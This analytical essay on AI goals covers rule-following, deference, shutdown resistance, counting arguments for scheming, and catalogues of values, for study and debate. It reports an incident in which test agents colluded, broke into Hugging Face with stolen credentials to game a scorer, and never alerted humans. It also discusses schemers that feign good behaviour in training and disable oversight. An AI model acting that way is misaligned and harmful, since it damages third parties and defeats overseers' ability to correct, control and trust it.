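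More generally, an agent may obey a rule to the letter and still defeat its purpose. A financial adviser who must never lie can ruin a client with carefully selected truths. If the agent also wants a distant result, each rule blocks some ways of getting it and makes the closest permitted alternative more attractive. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Carlsmith thinks it is worst when an AI has very many ways to take over, because even a complete ban on lying would leave many that don't involve lying. He adds that an AI with perfectly human moral rules would have the same problem.

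Developers also have to decide how much weight an agent should give a rule. If the weight is too small, the agent will break the rule when the stakes are high enough. If the rule is absolute, the agent may become useless. For example, an agent that could never risk even a tiny chance of saying something false could say almost nothing. Carlsmith therefore favours strong but finite weights, which a large enough temptation could in principle outweigh.

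### Deference to people

If an AI's goal were to remain subordinate to humans, as Ngo suggests, people could correct its other mistakes. An AI with exactly the right goals would not give people this ability. Carlsmith expects that even a powerful AI with perfect long-term values would take over, since it could do more good if nobody could stop it.

A system that tries to maximise obedience can be more dangerous than one that simply obeys. A system whose goal is to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it could follow none afterwards. It might also persuade people to give it thousands of easy instructions. Carlsmith wants a system that checks only whether the action it is considering follows its instructions now. Such a system would shut down when told to, even though this would prevent it from obeying later instructions.

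A perfectly deferential system could still be dangerous, depending on whom it obeys. It would be a great help to a general planning a coup, for example. And if its owner tells it to make as much money as possible over ten years, it takes on a long-term goal, with all the reasons to seek power that come with one. Carlsmith accepts that some systems will have such goals because people will ask for them, and that these systems will need strong motives to reject power.

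Thornley, who argued that agents can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable, proposes a narrower form of deference that uses such preferences. He wants an agent that cares how well it does in a run of a given length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. This lack of preference can't be strict indifference, although people often describe it that way. Suppose the agent makes pins, and is indifferent between making 20 in two hours and making either 10 or 11 in one hour. It would then have to be indifferent between making 10 and making 11 in one hour, so it would have no reason to do its job.

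An agent with no preference can avoid this, like the woman who couldn't rank teaching against nursing but still preferred the better-paid teaching job. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that someone will switch the pin-maker off after one hour, when it has made 10 pins, and that otherwise it will run for two and make 20. It can cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10% by blocking the switch, but this takes time and costs it one pin. An agent that maximises the expected number of pins compares

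0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15
0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18,

and blocks the switch. Thornley's agent compares runs of the same length. Blocking the switch gives it 9 pins instead of 10 in a short run, and 19 instead of 20 in a long one, so it leaves the switch alone.

This works only if resisting shutdown would take resources away from making pins. Otherwise, the agent would have no preference either way and might block the switch by chance. The proposal also doesn't stop the agent from stealing metal to make more pins in the first hour. People would have to notice the theft and switch the agent off, but at least the agent wouldn't divert resources to prevent that.

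### The break-in at Hugging Face

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 provide a test of these distinctions in systems capable of real harm. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and return a secret code as proof. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

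The agents' main motive seems to have been to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right codes without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. They hoped Hugging Face's private data would show how the scorer worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted the scorer's code, information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents broke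 in to steal solutions.

The agents obtained private database records and repositories, but found no general way to fool the scorer before Hugging Face blocked their access on 13 July. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer never made the check the agents had anticipated, so they could have passed by submitting the codes alone.

The agents' goal of passing a test within a few days was small and short-term, and would not normally be considered a dangerous ambition. They still took access to another company's servers because it seemed useful for passing the test. The case supports Carlsmith's observation that AI systems that seek power in harmful ways have so far mostly done so for goals people can easily understand, such as completing a task. The small goal may have limited the damage, since one coordinating agent appears to have lost interest in Hugging Face once it found no connection to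 the test. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The goal could also be fully met, since an agent either passes or fails. The agents already had everything they needed to pass, but they kept going because they falsely believed that the codes alone weren't enough. They weren't trying to gain a last fraction of a per cent of certainty.

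Some agents did observe rules of conduct. One asked the others for permission to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another refused, saying this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access, and the first agent dropped the idea. Both belonged to a group that was already using a computer it had broken into. A different agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials to explore them. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

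The agents deferred to each other more than to people. They assigned work, respected vetoes and sometimes treated the group as an authority they could report problems to. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

The systems were also less attached to their own survival than one might expect from the instrumental convergence thesis. Several, including one with a large budget left, risked or gave up their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. Their willingness to stop did not make them safe, because the others could use what they had learned and carry on.

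## Mapping the space of possible goals

The goal of passing a test this week concerns a single test and can be finished, while the goal of calculating digits of pi forever has no end and could use every computer in the world. To compare all the goals a system might have, we need a set of coordinates that separates differences like these. We also need a way to measure how much of the space of possible goals is dangerous, which is much harder.

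### Six coordinates

There is no standard way to classify goals, but writers on the subject often draw similar distinctions. The first is what a goal is about, which Ngo says can be outcomes, rules or the agent's own thinking. A goal can also be about how something happens, as when someone wants an election to be fair regardless of who wins.

The second is whether the goal refers to the agent itself. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith imagines one model that values its own survival and another that wants AI systems in general to gain power. The latter model's goal could be satisfied if a different system took over.

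The third and fourth dimensions are reach and time span. Carlsmith measures time span relative to training, so a "beyond-episode goal" concerns what happens after the episode. He defines an episode as the period over which training actually pushes the system to do well, and warns that this can be longer than the unit engineers call an episode.

The fifth is whether the goal can be completed. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses the example of hunger. Evolution made people care a great deal about getting enough food, but food is now fairly cheap, so hunger is easy to satisfy. An unintended preference that is just as easy to satisfy isn't dangerous in itself, but it becomes dangerous if the AI's best way to satisfy it is to get around its developers' control.

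The last is whether the goal is fixed or revisable, which depends on the agent as well as the goal. The table gives the most natural reading of each of eight goals.

| Goal | About | Refers to the agent? | Reach | Time span | Can be completed? | Fixed or revisable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win this game | Outcome | Yes | One board | Until the game ends | Yes | Fixed |
| Keep this room at 20 degrees | Outcome | No | One room | No end | No | Revisable, by turning a dial |
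| Have fair elections in this town | Process | No | One town | No end | No | Revisable, as ideas of fairness change |
| Never tell a lie | Own actions | Yes | Its own statements | Each moment | No | Usually fixed |
| Believe only what the evidence supports | Own thoughts | Yes | Its own mind | Each moment | No | Revisable, as it learns what good evidence is |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Outcome | No | Everywhere | No end | No | Fixed, in most versions |
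| Amass resources | Outcome | Yes | Everywhere | No end | No | Either |
| Do what this person would approve | Own actions | Yes | Whatever she asks about | Each decision | No | Revisable, as her opinions change |

The paperclip maker and the resource hoarder differ mainly in the third column. Only the paperclip maker could further its goal by giving everything it owns to a better paperclip maker.

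The coordinates also separate goals that sound alike. A commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* asked whether some of the following count as goals and others don't: doing what someone likes, doing what is good for her, and doing what she will reward. On a natural reading, the first is about the agent's present actions, the second is about her whole life, and the third is about what the agent receives, which it might get by deceiving her. Shah originally said that an agent is not itself goal-directed if it behaves that way only because it is looking at another agent. He later dropped that claim but still thought the distinction important.

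### How much of the space is dangerous

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the problem of measuring such a space with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is undefined until we specify how to choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick the two end points at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

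The same thing happens with goals. Suppose a robot makes candles, and it may or may not care how many candles there are on each of eight dates: the end of each of its first seven days, and a day a hundred years from now. We can call the robot dangerous if it cares about the last date, since it would then have a reason to secure a supply of wax and stop anyone from switching it off.

One way to measure the space is to give every utility function equal probability, much as in the theorems about power-seeking. If each of the eight dates is worth either 1 or 0, there are 2⁸ = 256 functions. The last date is worth 1 in 128 of them, so half the robots are dangerous.

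Another way to assign probabilities to goals is to favour those with short descriptions. Suppose a description lists the dates that matter, each date takes four bits, and each bit halves a goal's probability. Adding a date then makes a goal 16 times less likely. Each list without the last date can be paired with the same list plus that date, so only 1 robot in 17, or 6%, is dangerous. But a description could instead start from "always" and list the exceptions. Excluding the last date would then take four extra bits, and 16 robots in 17, or 94%, would be dangerous. Carlsmith finds it plausible that goals don't have time limits by default, which favours the second kind of description.

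The third way is to ask what a particular training process would produce. Suppose engineers count the candles at the end of the first day and keep only the robots that made the most. A robot that cares about any later date, and doesn't know how the engineers choose, will spend part of the first day making better moulds, so it will make fewer candles and the engineers will reject it. But if it knows that they will reject it for making too few, it may make as many candles as it can on the first day, whichever date it cares about. In that case, the engineers reject only the robot that doesn't care about candles on any date.

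| Starting spread | Dangerous before training | After training, if robots act directly on their goals | After training, if robots play along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over utility functions | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Short lists of dates that matter | 6% | 0% | 15% |
| "Always", with short lists of exceptions | 94% | 0% | 94% |

The share of dangerous robots therefore depends on the starting spread of goals, what the training rewards, and whether the robots understand that they are in training.

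A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* argued that the choice of probability distribution over goals matters less in practice, because human-friendly goals will be rare under almost any distribution unless someone builds very specific information into it. The author replied that this is itself a counting argument, about distributions instead of goals. The author suggested that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution commonly produces legs. We don't know how hard it is to design a training process that produces systems that won't kill us, and does so as regularly as evolution produces legs.

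The author still thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but this evidence is weaker the less the arguments reflect how developers train these systems. That seems right, because developers put a lot of specific information into training, so we can't infer how rare friendly goals will be after training from their rarity before it.

### Counting schemers

The last column of the table describes what Carlsmith calls scheming. A schemer does well in training to get power later, for itself or for other AI systems. It must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the episode, and conclude that a high score will help it get that power.

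Suppose engineers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't a schemer has to want something quite specific to score well, such as gold coins, the reward itself, or something that almost always appeared with coins in training. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, because each of these could give it a reason to collect coins for now. In that sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers would score well, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

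Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and writes in *The counting argument for scheming* that he is not sure how to make sense of its final step. Suppose you don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food, and his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. It would be a mistake to conclude that he probably ate Chinese food last night, because he may like Mexican food better. Training might likewise favour one kind of model even if there are more possible models of another kind.

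Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score highly, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He describes this as an argument from uncertainty about which goals training favours. The premise of simplicity arguments, by contrast, is that training favours simple goals, and their conclusion is that it favours schemers because so many different goals can lead to scheming.

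He doubts that simplicity makes much difference. A model that is good at its task will already have a concept of what its developers want, so making that its goal only requires pointing to the concept. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals. A 50-bit label can pick out any of them. If each bit takes one parameter and the label for the intended goal is about average in length, a simpler goal could save at most about 50 parameters, which is one part in 20 billion for a model with a trillion parameters.

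A schemer also has more to work out. For example, it has to keep checking whether it is time to act, and its developers may be offering it fake opportunities in order to catch it.

### Belrose and Pope's attack

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that this reasoning would also prove that neural networks can't learn. A network that has seen some examples could do almost anything on new ones, and most of the possibilities are wrong. By the same reasoning, there are "more" networks that memorise their examples than networks that learn the general rule, so we should expect training to produce one that memorises.

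The paper applies this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. The proportion of these functions that also get most other sums right is too small for standard software to calculate, yet networks trained on this task do learn to add.

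Bad networks also exist. When researchers rewarded networks for failing on new examples, the resulting networks were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on the rest. They were usually close to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility gets the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. They think the hazy argument also relies on this rule, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

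The most important reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* is that it counts functions when it should count parameter settings. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many settings can produce the same function. A commenter on the paper imagines a network with one megabyte of memory. If the network stores examples of addition in a half-megabyte table, the other half can contain anything, so there are about 2^(4,000,000) such networks. If it uses a one-kilobyte program for addition instead, nearly the whole megabyte is free, so there are almost 2^(8,000,000). Counting parameter settings therefore predicts that networks will learn to add.

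Another commenter concludes that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, since a shorter specification leaves more bits free. The commenter thinks schemers may be numerous for the same reason. A schemer can do well in training with any goal, and "have some goal or other" is shorter to specify than "have the goal of being helpful". The commenter concedes that this assumes a system already capable of scheming, and that counting provides negligible evidence where scheming isn't a real possibility.

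A third participant gave an example of training producing the intended goal even when that seemed unlikely. A program trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level learned to move right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training runs fixed this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those runs.

The replies show that Belrose and Pope's parody doesn't refute every counting argument. But anyone defending one now has to say how many parameter settings produce each goal, and nobody can do that for a large network. The 0.1% figure is no better supported, because rejecting a bad argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely.

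### Whether networks have separate goals

Counting goals also assumes that a network has a goal, an assumption Belrose and Pope call "goal realism". They favour "goal reductionism", the view that an AI learns many rules of thumb that different situations trigger, and that talk of goals is only a way of summarising its behaviour. They think training is unlikely to produce a "goal slot", a separate part of the network whose contents could be swapped while everything else worked as before. A network with a goal slot would have to keep information that was useless for its present goal in case another goal needed it.

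They add that even an explicit objective inside a system may not be the system's goal. Suppose a hospital program has a language model suggest plans for an operation, scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. With more and more plans to choose from, it would find ones that fool the scorer, such as cleaning the operating room over and over and never operating. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits.

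The experiments on game-playing networks partially support this view. Leela's preference for safe moves could override a winning line it had already found, which is hard to reconcile with a single goal controlling everything it does. But the Sokoban network had plans that researchers could read and redirect, and these were more than a summary of its behaviour.

Belrose and Pope also discuss an old puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies wants flies or little black dots. In the frog's natural surroundings the two are nearly always the same, so evolution can't select for one goal over the other. They say this selection isn't necessary, because a frog only has to behave well in the situations it is likely to meet. A commenter objected that this covers only the frog's ancestral environment, or an AI's training. The difference between the two goals matters a great deal in other environments,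 such as a pond with black beads hung over it.

### Which motives training would favour

The behavioural selection model, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in December 2025, relies on cause and effect instead of counting. It treats training as a process that selects "cognitive patterns", the parts of a system's thinking that drive its behaviour. A pattern is likely to influence the finished system if the actions it leads to in training cause it to be selected. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of pattern that this process would favour.

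| Pattern | What it wants | In training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | To be selected, or something close to that, such as reward | Gets the highest score it can | Looks for new ways to get what it wants |
| Schemer | Almost anything in the long term, with selection as a means | Gets the highest score it can | May disable oversight or try to take control |
| Kludge | A mixture of things that led to high scores | Gets the highest score it can | Probably not competent at unprecedented strategies |

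All three would cheat on a test if cheating raised their score. Seeing an AI cheat therefore doesn't reveal which kind it is, though a more capable version would act very differently depending on the kind. METR found that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to pass their test, which is consistent with both a fitness-seeker and a kludge.

All three patterns can earn the same score, so selection alone doesn't favor any of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and requires no extra reasoning about means. A schemer must work out why a high score would serve its real goal, while a reward-seeker already wants the score. This argument again requires deciding which goals are simple, but among far fewer candidates.

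The follow-up post says the model leaves out an AI's own reflection on what it wants, which may be the main cause of AI motives. The model also leaves out culture, which explains many human motives that natural selection doesn't. The post predicts that AI motives will keep changing after training as systems get better memories and communicate more with one another.

Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, like the role-play account of language models, explains an AI's behaviour largely by the traits of a character, the Assistant, which later training refines. The possible goals would then be mostly the motives of characters in human writing, and an obsession with paperclips would be rare among them. Anthropic doesn't know whether later training also gives models goals that don't belong to any character. It expects developers to keep increasing the amount of this training, which might make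 the account less accurate.

### Whether any goal can go with any intelligence

Measuring the space of possible goals assumes that we know its limits. In the same 2012 paper as the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. If he is right, no level of intelligence guarantees good or sensible goals.

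The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A thermostat can't have justice as a goal, because it has no way to represent justice. A highly intelligent system whose only goal was to become stupid would soon lose its intelligence.

Some philosophers object that there are moral truths, and that anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them, so a sufficiently intelligent system would come to have good goals. Bostrom's definition avoids this objection, because a system could be excellent at finding means to ends and still lack whatever it takes to be moved by moral truths. A system might also fully understand that something is wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

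The thesis doesn't cover which combinations are likely. A commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argued that one can always build an optimiser with a fixed goal by putting a mind inside a loop that scores its plans. They called this inefficient and, for most goals, a very bad idea. If Belrose and Pope are right that goal slots are inefficient, training may rarely produce a system whose goal can be swapped, though engineers could still build one on purpose.

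### Whether goals stay where they are

A goal can be mapped only if it stays stable for long enough. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that no intelligent system we know of has unchangeable final goals. It argues that people and animals instead have values that influence their decisions in some contexts but not others. Fear, play, friendship and love presumably spread because they helped our ancestors survive and have children, yet people value friendship for its own sake. If evolution turned means into ends, training could do the same in AI systems.

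The author calls all this low-confidence speculation. One commenter accepted the description of human values but thought agents would still remove the inconsistencies they noticed among their current values. Agents could do this without becoming utility maximisers, and they might not want to become maximisers, since that would mean changing themselves in ways their current values oppose. The author makes the same point by asking whether you would take a pill that turned you into a maximiser of one simple utility function.

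Another commenter replied that agents who would refuse the pill might still build such a machine. Humans are already building AI systems whose designs are nothing like their own. A world of agents with changeable values could therefore end up controlled by one with a fixed goal.

Schemers play along with training to protect their goals, so they depend especially on those goals staying the same. Carlsmith asks us to imagine someone who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting every neuron in his brain to make him stack better. He may come out obsessed with bricks, or wanting to support a different charity. Training adjusts a network in much the same way, so a schemer might lose its original goal. Katja Grace also pointed out to Carlsmith that once a model plays along, any other schemer's goal would produce the same behaviour,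 so training wouldn't stop its goal from drifting to a different one.

This weakens the motive for scheming but doesn't remove it. A model might tolerate some drift, or expect that whatever replaces it will still have values closer to its own than human values are.

### Catalogues of goals

All these arguments are about goals a system could have. Researchers have also listed the goals people report and the values AI models express.

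In 2017 the psychologist Jennifer Talevich and colleagues published a taxonomy of 161 human motives collected from a century of psychological writing. They grouped the motives by how similar people judged them to be. The three broadest groups, which they named meaning, communion and agency, divided into nine smaller ones, such as family, health, and financial and occupational success.

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) drew its list of values from conversations. The researchers took 700,000 conversations that users had with Claude during one week in February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers involved some judgement and not just facts. They used Claude to identify the values in its answers, counting as a value anything that seemed to express a view of what is good or important. This produced 3,307 values, which they sorted into five groups: practical, epistemic, social,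 protective and personal. Helpfulness, professionalism and transparency were among the most common.

The two catalogues are hard to compare because most of the values in Anthropic's aren't goals in the ordinary sense. "Clarity", for example, describes how Claude writes an answer. On the coordinates above, it concerns Claude's own actions, applies only within the conversation and lasts only as long as the reply. Many of the human motives, such as raising a family, concern events over decades. This difference may be due more to the conversations studied than to Claude, since a request for help with a cover letter gives a model little chance to show what it would do over ten years.

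Neither catalogue records how strongly anyone holds a value or what they would give up for it. Claude may express professionalism so often simply because many users ask about work. The human taxonomy groups motives by how similar they seem, so neighboring motives could still differ greatly in scope or time span. It also includes only motives that psychologists have thought to write about, so it omits goals that people don't have, such as filling the universe with paperclips.

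The most serious gap is values that a system has a reason to hide. A schemer would express helpfulness and transparency in its conversations as long as this served its purpose, and Anthropic's method would record both.
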